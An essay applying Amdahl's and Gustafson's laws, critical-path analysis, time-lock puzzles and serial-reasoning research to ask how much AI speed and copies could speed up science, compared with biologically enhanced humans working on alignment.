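# Serial bottlenecks and Amdahl's law as limits on the value of AI speed and copies

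## Speed, copies, enhanced humans and Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer engineering about how much sooner a job finishes when more processors share it. Almost every job has a part that cannot be divided among processors, called the serial bottleneck, which sets a minimum finishing time no matter how many processors are added. The same reasoning applies to thinking. An AI system can run faster than human thought, and its operators can start thousands of instances of it at once, whereas a person thinks at roughly one pace and there is only one of each person. The value of these two advantages depends on how much of the work can use them.

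The comparison is most relevant to a proposal to raise human intelligence by biological means so that people can steer the arrival of advanced AI. An enhanced human would think better, but still at about human speed, and could not be copied. If an AI system and an enhanced human think equally well, the AI still has the advantages of speed and copies. Its lead, measured by how many times faster it finishes a given kind of work, then depends on arithmetic that the computer designer Gene Amdahl sketched in 1967.

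### The case for enhancing people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue for enhancing human intelligence in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website. They want to solve the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI that reliably pursues what its makers intended. They think the problem is solvable in principle but far beyond today's researchers. Many in the field would like AI systems to solve it, but Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to do so would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its answer was right. They would rather give the problem to people somewhat smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann. They think alignment researchers today are in much the same position as alchemists, who could not tell real knowledge of how to make gold from the feeling of having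 it, and that smarter people might notice when they are fooling themselves.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), describes a second hope in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, there would be less reason to gamble on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. He also expects a richer and smarter society to be better able to monitor AI developers. He therefore wants enhanced people both to get a few hard questions right and to produce a great deal of science. Speed and copies may not matter equally for these two jobs.

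Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the AI race first, and then to give a large number of enhanced researchers years or decades to work. People often mistake this for a plan to keep up with AI in a race, but they explicitly rule that out, and do not expect such researchers to beat the AI industry to an aligned superintelligence six years from now. Even with a halt, the comparison with AI matters, because the rival proposal is to let AI systems, which are fast and easy to copy, do the alignment research, and because the halt may end early.

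The enhancement method closest to practice is embryo selection, in which a clinic fertilises several eggs, reads each embryo's genome and implants the one with the best predicted score. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, expected it to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. Using the genetics of 2016 and 2017, Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the upper bound at 9 IQ points for choosing the best of ten embryos. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Common genetic variants explain about a third of the variance in measured intelligence, and the variance among one couple's embryos is about half of that. With a population standard deviation of 15 IQ points, the standard deviation among the embryos is then about 6 points. The best of ten is on average some 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or a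 little over 9 points. Actual predictors capture only part of that third, so a clinic would get less, and *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical review, notes that published estimates of the gain disagree.

Larger gains would require repeated selection. In iterated embryo selection, laboratories would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the chosen embryos, combine them and select again, repeating this for several generations in a dish. The EA Forum's entry *Iterated embryo selection* gives a theoretical gain of several standard deviations in a fraction of the time one human takes to grow up. The main obstacle is that nobody can yet reliably make the eggs and sperm.

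In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen sets a still higher target of many people seven standard deviations above the mean. That is about one person in a trillion, or an IQ of 205 if the scale were meaningful that far out. His own estimate, which combines today's genetic scores with selection methods that laboratories have yet to develop, falls well short of this. Genetic scores that explain about a ninth of the variance correlate with intelligence at about one third, so selecting for ten standard deviations on the score would raise intelligence by a little over three, or about 50 IQ points. A child of average parents would then have an IQ of around 150, which several million living people already have. The rest of the gain would have to come from exceptional parents or better scores. The estimate also assumes that the effects of thousands of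 variants keep adding up far outside the range in which geneticists measured them.

Enhanced humans would also take a long time to produce. Reprogramming a cell so that it develops into a healthy child is an unsolved problem, which Benson-Tilsen calls the main bottleneck, and the child then has to grow up. A commenter on his *New cause area* (2026) put the delay from birth to active research at 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen would say 15 to 20, since von Neumann was doing important mathematics at about 20. He argues in that post that faster work on enhancement might bring a way out of the AI problem in 40 years instead of 50. Editing the brains of adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but he puts its optimistic ceiling at two or three standard deviations, and delivering the edits is still an unsolved problem. In *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects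 I’d like to see* (2026), about a fund planning to spend $2–4 million on the field this year, he says he sees no quicker route likely to work.

Brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running it as software, would give people speed and copies too, since an emulated mind could be copied and could run faster on better hardware. Benson-Tilsen regards it as the riskiest approach on his list, partly because even a partial success might be a big step towards AGI. In this comparison, an emulated person is closer to an AI system than to an enhanced human.

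### Speed, copies and quality

Serial speed, k in the formulas below, is how many times faster than a human one AI instance completes a chain of thought. The number of copies, N, is how many instances work at the same time. Quality is how good a mind's individual steps and choices are, regardless of its speed or the number of copies.

Speed helps both to finish one task sooner and to finish more tasks in the same time, whereas copies help mainly with the second. A thousand translators can translate a thousand novels in the time one translator takes to translate one. They can also split a single novel into passages of a few paragraphs each, though somebody then has to reconcile the names and the tone. If they have only a single sonnet to translate, most of them will have nothing useful to do. A translator who works ten times faster is useful in all three cases.

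Enhanced humans can also work in teams, so N can exceed 1 for them too. But each additional enhanced person takes about two decades to raise and train, and then starts work without knowing what their colleagues know. A new copy of an AI system starts with everything the original learned in training.

Quality of thought differs from speed and copies because it changes how much work there is to do. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein, who found general relativity from a few hints, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. A weaker physicist might have needed that comparison. On this view, a better thinker skips experiments and dead ends, and it is far from obvious that any number of weaker thinkers could do the same. Adding more alchemists, for example, would only have produced more alchemy. tsvibt makes this argument most strongly for problems that allow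 only one attempt, where nobody can learn from a fatal mistake and theory has to replace trial and error.

Equal quality is therefore a large assumption, and it favors the humans if AI keeps improving. The forum post *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* asks why a person with an IQ of 200 should be able to control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. An IQ of 2,000 is meaningless, but the worry still makes sense, and Benson-Tilsen's target is almost exactly a person with an IQ of 200. Holding quality equal sets this worry aside and leaves the narrower question of how much speed and copies are worth on their own.

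### Amdahl's argument and the formula

In the 1960s some computer designers held that single machines had reached their limits and that further progress lay in connecting many of them. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, disagreed. He noted that for ten years about 40% of executed instructions had gone to "data management housekeeping", the work of organising and moving the data used in a calculation. He thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Housekeeping also seemed to be sequential, so extra processors would not help with it. A job can run at most five times faster if 20% of the work is sequential, and a little over seven times faster if 13% is, so Amdahl put the ceiling at five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing sped up by nearly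 as much, which in present terms is an argument for speed over copies.

The 1967 article contains no equations, as the editors of a 2007 reprint remark. Others put the argument into the form that engineers now use, and it takes two lines to derive. Let one processor take one unit of time over a job, and let p be the share of the job that processors can divide among themselves. With N processors the divisible share takes p/N and the rest still takes 1 − p. The speedup is the old time over the new:

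speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

As N grows, p/N approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). For a job that is 95% divisible, the limit is 20 times. Ten processors give a speedup of 6.9 times, a hundred give 16.8 and a thousand give 19.6. Adding another 999,000 processors raises the speedup by less than 0.5.

The formula overstates the benefit of copies because it leaves out the overhead of coordinating them. Amdahl did account for such overhead when he estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one. He put their performance at 1.8 times that of one, because they would interfere with each other when both needed the same memory.

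### Two kinds of remainder

For minds the formula needs one refinement. The part that copies cannot share may consist of thinking, which a faster mind finishes sooner, or of waiting for something outside the mind altogether, such as a clinical trial. So split a task into three shares. Divisible work, d, is work that copies can divide and do at the same time. Chained work, c, is thinking in which each step needs the result of the one before. Waiting time, w, is time that some outside process sets. The three add up to 1, the time that one human of the same quality would need. The elapsed time for N copies running at speed k is then:

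elapsed time = d/(kN) + c/k + w, where d + c + w = 1

The speedup is 1 divided by this sum. Adding copies reduces only the first term, raising speed reduces the first two, and neither reduces w. If w is zero, the speedup is k times what Amdahl's law gives. If c is zero, speed and copies are interchangeable, so a hundred copies at tenfold speed do as well as a thousand at human speed. If both c and w are above zero, an unlimited number of copies leaves c/k + w, and unlimited speed leaves w.

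Suppose a project would take one person 100 days, 95 of them on divisible work. A thousand copies working at human speed would finish the divisible work in a little over two hours, but the other five days would remain, so the project would take 5.1 days, a speedup of 19.6. If the copies also ran ten times faster and the five days were spent on thinking in which each step depends on the last, those days would shrink to half a day and the speedup would rise to 196. If the five days were instead spent waiting for cells to grow, they wouldn't shrink, and the speedup would be only 20.

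| Copies (N) | Speed (k) | Speedup if the other 5% is chained | Speedup if the other 5% is waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 196 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,963 | 20 |

Even a short wait can greatly reduce the speedup. If a hundred-day project has five serial days, four spent thinking and one waiting, a thousand copies at tenfold speed achieve a speedup of 71, compared with 196 if there were no waiting. That one day removes almost two thirds of the speedup. Estimates of AI's advantage are therefore very sensitive to w, the fraction of the project spent waiting, which people seldom measure. Two forecasters who agree about everything an AI can do may still disagree by a factor of three or more about how soon it will finish.

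### Gustafson's reply

Amdahl's formula holds the size of the job constant. John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, thought this was the wrong quantity to hold constant. His group had run three physics programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share of each was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula predicts speedups of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) reported speedups of 1,021 for a calculation of stress in a beam, 1,020 for surface waves and 1,016 for an unstable fluid flow.

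His explanation was that nobody buys a bigger machine to run the same problem. Scientists given more processors use a finer grid or simulate more steps, and expect the answer in about the same time as before. The serial parts, such as loading the program, hardly grow with the problem, while the parallel part grows in proportion to N. So hold the running time fixed instead. If a share s′ of the time on the parallel machine is serial and p′ is parallel, a single processor would need s′ + Np′ to do the same enlarged job:

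scaled speedup = s′ + Np′ = N + (1 − N)s′

With a 5% serial share and a thousand processors, this gives 950, where Amdahl's formula gave 19.6.

The two results are consistent because Amdahl's formula uses the serial share of the running time on one processor, while Gustafson's uses the share on the parallel machine. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* gives the example of a job that runs on ten processors and spends 60% of its elapsed time in serial work. Putting 0.6 into Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 4.6, while putting it into Amdahl's gives 1.6. If the job takes one unit of time on the ten processors, a single processor would need 0.6 units for the serial part and 4 for the rest. The serial share on one processor is therefore only 13%, and with that share Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6. Similarly, a serial share of 0.4% on Sandia's machine corresponds to about four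 millionths of the time one processor would need. Gustafson had found that the serial share is not fixed and falls as people take on larger jobs.

For AI systems, which of the two readings fits depends on what people want from the copies. A thousand copies can screen a thousand times as many candidate drugs in a month, or read far more of an AI system's logs before a fixed deadline, and Gustafson's figure describes those gains fairly. It is a poor guide to jobs with no useful larger version. More copies don't shorten the time needed to test one drug in patients, and they help prove a particular theorem sooner only if they get through its chain of steps sooner. Copies add breadth, so they help a task only to the extent that it lacked breadth.

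### The critical path

Both laws treat a project as a few lumps of time laid end to end. Real projects branch, and some parts can go on while others wait. Project planners and computer scientists handle this by drawing tasks as boxes, with an arrow wherever one task needs the result of another. The longest chain of arrows, measured in time, is the critical path, and it sets the shortest possible duration of the project. Consider a small study with five tasks and two chains:

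- choose the question (2 days) → write the code (6 days) → run the experiment (5 days) → analyse the results (3 days), 16 days in all
- choose the question (2 days) → read the literature (10 days) → analyse the results (3 days), 15 days in all

A lone researcher who reads while the experiment runs finishes in 21 days. If a colleague does the reading, the study takes 16 days, the length of the first chain. Adding more workers then saves no time unless they can divide a task on that chain. A thousand copies splitting the reading would finish ten days of work in minutes, but the study would still take 16 days. Much of the disagreement about automated research is over whether a study can be reorganized to shorten that chain, for example by splitting up the code or replacing the experiment with a simulation.

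Speed changes which chain is critical and how much of it is waiting. At tenfold speed, the thinking on the first chain shrinks from 11 days to 1.1 while the experiment still takes 5, so the study takes 6.1 days. Waiting now makes up more than four fifths of the critical path, up from about a third. The diagram also shows that the formula should count a wait towards w only if it lies on the critical path. The researcher working alone lost no time to the five-day experiment because there was reading to do while it ran. A faster researcher would finish that reading sooner and may then have to wait for the experiment.

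## Reasoning steps that depend on earlier steps

A critical path can be long because of waiting or because of chained thinking, in which each step depends on the one before it (the share c in the formula). Speed shortens chained thinking and copies do not, so the value of copies depends on how much thinking is actually chained. The clearest example comes from cryptographers, who deliberately designed a computation whose steps must be done in order.

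### The time-lock puzzle

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted to lock a message, such as an auction bid or a diary, so that nobody, not even the sender, could read it until a set time had passed. Encrypting it with a key short enough to guess doesn't guarantee the delay, because the guessing can be divided completely among computers. If one computer would need about a month to find the key, a thousand computers can each try a thousandth of the keys and finish within an hour.

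Rivest, Shamir and Wagner designed a puzzle that is solved by repeated squaring instead of guessing. The person setting the puzzle picks two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product n. The solver starts from a number a, squares it, keeps only the remainder after dividing by n, then squares that remainder, repeating the process t times. Each squaring needs the previous remainder, so a solver with a thousand computers can use only one of them. They compared this to having a baby, which two women cannot do in four and a half months. A faster computer does help, because it finishes each squaring sooner.

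The setter also needs the answer, to lock the message with it, and uses a shortcut to get it. Anyone who knows p and q can work out (p − 1)(q − 1), and the remainders of the powers of a on division by n repeat with that period. So the setter can replace the enormous exponent 2^t with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, take p = 7, q = 11, a = 2 and ten squarings. The solver gets the remainders 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The setter calculates that (p − 1)(q − 1) is 60 and that 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 60, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. In a puzzle with trillions of squarings, the setter's route takes a few thousand multiplications. To use the shortcut, anybody else would first have to factor n, which for large enough primes takes far longer than the squarings.

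In 1999 Rivest set such a puzzle, called LCS35, for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, and meant it to last 35 years. In a 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he explained that he had estimated that a computer of the day could do 3,000 squarings a second and that computers would get about 65 times faster over the period, so he set the puzzle at about 80 trillion squarings. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, finished them in April 2019 on an ordinary PC processor, 15 years early. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* gives his computing time as three and a half years, and Rivest gives it as three years and three months. By either figure, he averaged more than 700,000 squarings a second, about 250 times the 1999 rate. Weeks later, a team led by Simon Peffers finished after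 only two months of computing, using a new squaring method on a programmable chip.

Rivest's forecast failed because he overestimated how long each squaring would take. He told MIT CSAIL that no one had found a way around the 80 trillion squarings, but that each took far fewer resources than he had predicted. Some of the gain probably came from doing parts of each squaring in parallel, which Rivest and colleagues had said might be possible to a small degree, and the rest came from faster computation. Even when the length of a chain is known exactly, its running time is hard to predict. For the successor puzzle, Rivest's talk gave a target of 50 years, while MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives a minimum of 15.

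Nobody has proved that the squarings must happen one after another. Rivest and colleagues wrote only that the process "seems" sequential and that they knew of no obvious way to parallelise it much. Similar assumptions have failed, including one about MinRoot, a calculation that Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues (2024) studied in *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions*. The blockchain network Ethereum planned to use MinRoot because it was supposed to take a fixed time however many processors an attacker owned. MinRoot's slow step is a fifth root modulo a 256-bit prime, which its designers assumed would take about 256 squarings in a row.

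The attack uses the fact that the fifth root of a product is the product of the fifth roots. The attacker prepares a table of roots in advance. Many processors then each multiply the input by a different random number whose root they already know. If the result is in the table, the processor looks up its root and divides by the random number's root. A refined version needs about half a billion processors and a very large table, and cuts 256 time units to 13. Biryukov and colleagues doubt that anyone could build it soon, but the developers put their plans on hold. The attack does not apply to Rivest's puzzle, for which there is a proof that any shortcut using only ordinary arithmetic operations would be as hard as factoring n.

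Adding copies of a mind is like adding processors, and half a billion processors shortened the chain by only a factor of 20, after someone had found a clever piece of algebra. The setter of the time-lock puzzle has a far more effective shortcut that requires knowing one fact and no extra processors. A better thinker has a similar advantage over extra copies, because it may not have to go through the chain.

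### Problems that seem sequential by nature

Rivest's puzzle is artificial, but complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, suggests that many ordinary problems resemble it. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) begins with an exception, sorting. To sort n items, a separate processor compares each pair and records which item is larger. Adding up an item's records gives its place in the order. Processors can add the records in pairs, then add the results in pairs, halving the number of sums each round. A thousand items need about a million processors but only about ten rounds of adding, while a single processor would make around ten thousand comparisons one at a time.

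Complexity theorists call a problem highly parallel if processors whose number grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of that size. These problems make up the class NC. The class P contains the problems that a single processor can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. Every problem in NC is also in P, but nobody knows whether every problem in P is also in NC.

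P-complete problems are the problems in P least likely to have highly parallel methods. A fast parallel program can translate any problem in P into a P-complete one, so a highly parallel method for a single P-complete problem would yield one for every problem in P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a network of logic gates from its inputs. Each gate has to wait for the gates that feed it, and no one knows a general way to avoid this. Linear programming, which businesses use to allocate resources under constraints, is also P-complete. Most computer scientists believe that P-complete problems are inherently sequential because decades of work have produced no highly parallel method for any of them, but this has not been proved.

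Even if the belief is right, it implies less than the phrase "inherently sequential" suggests. Suppose a circuit has a million gates arranged in a thousand layers of a thousand. A thousand processors can evaluate it layer by layer in a thousand steps, a thousand times faster than one processor. The circuit value problem is P-complete because some circuits are nearly as deep as they are large, and for those the speedup disappears. The depth of the particular circuit, which is its critical path, limits how much copies can help. Knowing that a research task belongs to a P-complete family is therefore not enough to determine its c.

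### One long chain of thought against many short ones

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, apply this theory to machine learning. They compare an easy Sudoku, where a player can fill in many blanks independently, with a hard one, where each blank depends on the others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total computing as one hard puzzle, but more processors speed up only the stack. They hypothesize that many important problems, including reasoning and decision-making, are like the hard puzzle, so progress on them requires more steps in sequence and not just more computing.

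The theory applies directly to language models, most of which are transformers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the text at once. One pass therefore has the same number of sequential steps however hard the question is, and earlier theoretical work showed that such a network can't solve inherently serial problems in general. Writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, removes this limit. The model writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and each new token can build on all the earlier ones, so a longer chain allows more sequential steps. A 2024 paper by Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma showed that a transformer that writes T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can.

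The hypothesis is weakest for mathematical question answering. Liu and colleagues argue that this task is likely to be inherently serial because the solution to a school arithmetic problem can be drawn as a network of operations, and evaluating such networks in general is P-complete. But P-completeness describes the worst cases, and a typical school problem has only a handful of operations, often including several that a pupil could do in any order. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most practical cases of a serial problem may have parallel solutions, and that an approximate answer may be enough. They add that for problems harder than those in P, the amount of computing is the main limit, rather than its order. Much research may be like this, since finding a proof can mean searching a vast number of candidates, which copies can divide among themselves.

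On four sets of competition-level and easier mathematics problems, Aggarwal and Welleck found that one longer chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. On graduate-level science questions, Muennighoff and colleagues found that longer chains kept improving accuracy until the model filled its context window, while the gains from voting levelled off. Similarly, in a task that required a simulated humanoid to move, doubling the depth of the neural network worked better than making it 16 times wider.

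Voting levels off because it amplifies whichever answer a single chain is more likely to give. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a short chain gets it right 60% of the time. A majority vote among 25 independent chains is then right about 85% of the time. If the short chain is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 15% of the time, and adding voters makes it worse. Copies of one model are not independent, as they tend to share blind spots, so the 85% figure overstates the gain.

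These results are weaker evidence against copies than they look. The voters each answer the whole question separately instead of dividing the work, so they are a poor model of a research team. Holding total tokens constant also leaves out the time that copies save. Ten chains of a thousand tokens, run in parallel, finish in about a tenth of the time of one chain of ten thousand. The experiments show that the long chain uses its computing better, but someone with computing to spare and a deadline might still prefer the ten short ones.

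A model can also divide its own reasoning by writing a plan, running several branches at once and merging the results. Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to do this for Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. It solved more puzzles in the same elapsed time than a model reasoning in a single chain. Countdown suits the method because it is a search through many combinations. On other problems, the gain depends on how long the planning and merging take. If a solution takes 10,000 tokens, with 3,000 for planning and merging and 7,000 split evenly among seven branches, the longest path is 4,000 tokens and the model finishes 2.5 times as fast. More branches could raise the speedup to at most about 3.3 times.

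### Guessing ahead

Copies can save time even when each step depends on the one before, if they guess. Before a step's result is known, one copy can start the next step assuming the result will be yes, while another assumes it will be no. When the result arrives, one of them has already done the next step. Mathematicians do something similar when they prove theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproven.

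The number of copies needed rises very quickly with the number of steps. To do ten yes-or-no steps in the time of one, a team needs a copy for every possible sequence of earlier results, 1,023 in all. Twenty steps take about a million. If each step has ten possible results, a thousand copies cannot quite manage four steps at once. Liu and colleagues point out a similar limit for sequential decisions. Whole sequences can be generated at random and checked in parallel, but the number needed before one fits grows exponentially with the length. A 2025 paper by Mirtaheri and colleagues shows that, for language models on certain problems about whether two points in a network are connected, one long chain of thought can do as much as exponentially many short ones.

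So if each step in a chain has two possible results, a thousand copies can finish the chain perhaps ten times sooner, and a single instance running ten times as fast can do the same. Copies are almost no help when a step has too many possible results to list, as with the remainders in Rivest's puzzle. Research has steps of both kinds. A drug either binds to a protein or doesn't, so a team can plan for both results. But nobody can list a result such as Einstein's field equations beforehand, and the work that followed from those equations could not have started without them.

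### Teams of agents

The examples so far concern single problems. Software engineers already run teams of AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, so we can measure how closely Amdahl's bound describes these teams. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to five agents on sets of 20 small programming jobs. Together, the jobs in a set produced a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of simulated data or a program that draws an image. The researchers fixed the dependencies between jobs in advance and made a highly parallel, a mixed and a highly serial version of each set. Each team used one model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, and each condition ran five times.

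Amdahl's formula gives the best speedup that each version allows:

| Version | Independent jobs out of 20 | Bound with five agents | Bound with unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 18 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Mixed | 10 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Highly serial | 4 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the jobs, so the agents had little to coordinate. The speedups followed the order that Amdahl's law predicts, and the serial version gained almost nothing from extra agents. The highly parallel version averaged a speedup of 2.19, significantly below the bound. The GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams caused most of this shortfall, and the Claude teams' shortfall was not significant.

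In the second experiment the agents chose their own jobs, and the median speedup over all runs fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent working alone. Agents edited the same file at the same time and overwrote each other's changes, rewrote files that a teammate had finished, and started jobs whose prerequisites did not exist yet. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Self-organised teams did lose less time waiting for their slowest agent, because a fast agent could pick up work that a slow one would otherwise have held up. The median delay was 1.42 seconds, against 2.64 in teams with fixed assignments.

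Extra agents also cost money. On serial jobs, teams with assigned work used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and were only 1.13 times as fast. In self-organised teams, token use grew with team size, but speed did not.

Amdahl's law assumes that adding a processor never slows a job down, so its predicted speedup is never below 1. Adding an overhead that grows with the team allows for slowdowns. Suppose 90% of a job can be divided among agents, and each agent adds coordination work worth 1% of the job. The elapsed time is then 0.9/N + 0.1 + 0.01N, which is lowest at about ten agents, where the speedup is 3.4. Without the overhead, the speedup would approach 10 as the team grew. With it, a hundred agents are slower than one agent alone. Human teams have the same problem, and Frederick Brooks remarked that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Faster agents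 also exchange messages faster, so raising their speed reduces the time spent on both coordination and the work itself.

Splitting sequential reasoning among several agents can also reduce accuracy. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working separately, agents debating, agents under a coordinator, and a mixture of the last two. If one agent needs 50 model calls, four agents working separately need about 200, and four agents debating for three rounds need about 600. According to Mieczkowski and colleagues' summary of the results, teams tend to do better on tasks that divide well but can do worse than a single agent on sequential tasks, because of communication overhead and coordination errors.

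The match with Amdahl's bound is good evidence that the arithmetic applies to language models as well as processors, but poor evidence of how much real work must be done in sequence, because the experimenters chose that proportion themselves when they wrote the 20 jobs. Agents on a real project must also work out which tasks depend on others, and may discover this late. A team of five is also small, although the formula suggests that a larger one would have helped only with the highly parallel version.

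### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated chess player in the world, played a single game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. Each side had 24 hours for a move, and the World team chose its moves by vote. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, with four young players as official advisers. The most influential adviser was 15-year-old Irina Krush, who proposed an early move that was new to the opening. She and others on the public forum pooled the participants' analysis. The game was close for most of its length, and Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

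Almost none of the participants could have lasted so long against Kasparov on their own, so numbers made up for some of the gap in quality. The game suited a large team because different people could examine different continuations at the same time, and anyone who found a refutation could show it to everyone else. The moves still had to be chosen in order, since nobody can usefully analyse the fortieth before seeing the thirty-ninth, but the number of moves did not matter because the team had a day for each. With three minutes per move, the World could hardly have collected its votes.

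A few strong players still had to combine the analysis, and the voters mostly followed their recommendations. The game therefore does not show that a crowd of average players can match a champion, especially since it is only one game and the crowd lost. Copies of an AI system could share notes without the forum's quarrels, but they would be more likely than the World's players to overlook the same move because they are copies of a single mind.

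### Chained by nature or by habit

Nobody has measured how much of research reasoning consists of steps that depend on earlier ones. The historical record is a poor guide because a person working alone does everything in sequence, whether or not the steps depend on one another. A mathematician who proves five lemmas in five months might have needed all five months, or might have finished in one with four colleagues. The finished paper shows which lemmas use which, so a reader could work out the proof's critical path, its longest chain of dependent steps. But the paper leaves out the failed attempts, which often suggested the next idea, so the chain of steps that led to the proof may be much longer.

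There is reason to expect that some of these dependent steps can be avoided or done in parallel. Researchers have always been scarce, so people had little reason to look for ways to divide a line of thought among a thousand of them. Researchers can also sometimes change the question. Liu and colleagues mention that computers can tell whether a number is prime without finding its factors, which seems to be much harder. Greenlaw and colleagues similarly advise an engineer whose design problem turns out to be P-complete to relax the problem and stop looking for the perfect parallel method.

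Some problems are hard to divide among copies because the next question is unknown until the last one has an answer. Early work in a field is often like this, because researchers have not settled the basic concepts and cannot list subtasks to hand out. Yudkowsky and Soares, who compare alignment research to alchemy, think it is in that state. If so, it would benefit more from a fast or unusually good thinker than from a thousand copies. But this is their judgment, and they have not measured the field's critical path.

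Amdahl's law limits the speedup from adding copies to 20 times if 5% of a project must be done in sequence, and to 2 times if half of it must. Logs from AI companies that use large teams of agents for research could narrow this range if they recorded which results each agent needed before it could start.

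## Physical experiments that take a fixed time

Running an AI faster or making more copies of it does not make cells in a dish grow faster. Waiting for such processes, the share w in the formula, is common in the natural sciences. Cell cultures take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and trials in people take years, or decades if they measure how long patients live. Physicists may wait years for a new instrument or for an event they cannot cause, such as a total eclipse. How much these waits limit AI depends on how long each one lasts and how many must happen one after another.

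### The delay of one experiment and the number run at once

With enough money, laboratory space and subjects, a thousand copies of an AI system could run a thousand experiments at once, but no experiment would finish sooner than if it were run alone.

Running more experiments at once can still save time by reducing the number of rounds. Suppose a chemist wants the lowest of 1,000 temperature settings at which a reaction works, and each test takes a week. If she runs one test at a time, she can start in the middle and halve the range each week, so she needs ten weeks and ten tests. If she runs nine at a time, she can cut the range to a tenth each week, so she needs three weeks and 27 tests. If she runs 999 at once, she needs one week, and adding more tests saves no more time. Thinking faster hardly helps her, since choosing the next temperature takes seconds.

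The total wait is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the delay of each round. More laboratory capacity and better choices of experiments reduce the number of rounds, but only a different kind of experiment reduces the delay.

Researchers looking for rare events can shorten a study by enrolling more patients, up to a point. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand each year, they need about 3,000 patient-years of observation. They could follow 3,000 patients for a year or 36,000 for a month. But if a drug takes five years to damage the liver, a one-month study can't detect the damage, however many patients it includes.

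### Kelly and Amodei on the pace of science

In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, *Wired* founding editor Kevin Kelly argued against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine could solve problems by thought alone. He described a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out how proteins fold within hours, orders custom ones from online laboratories and has working nanotechnology a few days later. Kelly expected "not much" to happen on the day after such an AI appeared. He argued that nobody can work out how cells age from the existing literature because it lacks the necessary data, and living things produce new data only as fast as their metabolism allows. Similarly, he argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run fast, he added, but they must be checked against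 the real processes, which run at their own speed.

Kelly makes a good argument against a transformation in days, but it is a weak guide to what would happen over ten years because he never estimated how much of the time in science is spent waiting. He agreed that a superhuman AI would speed up discovery, and his argument is as consistent with a doubling of the pace as with a fiftyfold increase.

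In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology, imagines millions of AI instances, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would limit them. First, the outside world moves at its own speed, and many experiments must build on earlier ones. Second, data may be missing, as in particle physics. Third, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much better than people do now. Fourth, laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts. The fifth limit is the laws of physics. He expects AI to get around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing a test in cells that replaces one in animals.

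He guesses that such AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, and thinks more talent could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists knew of the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could be used for gene editing. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

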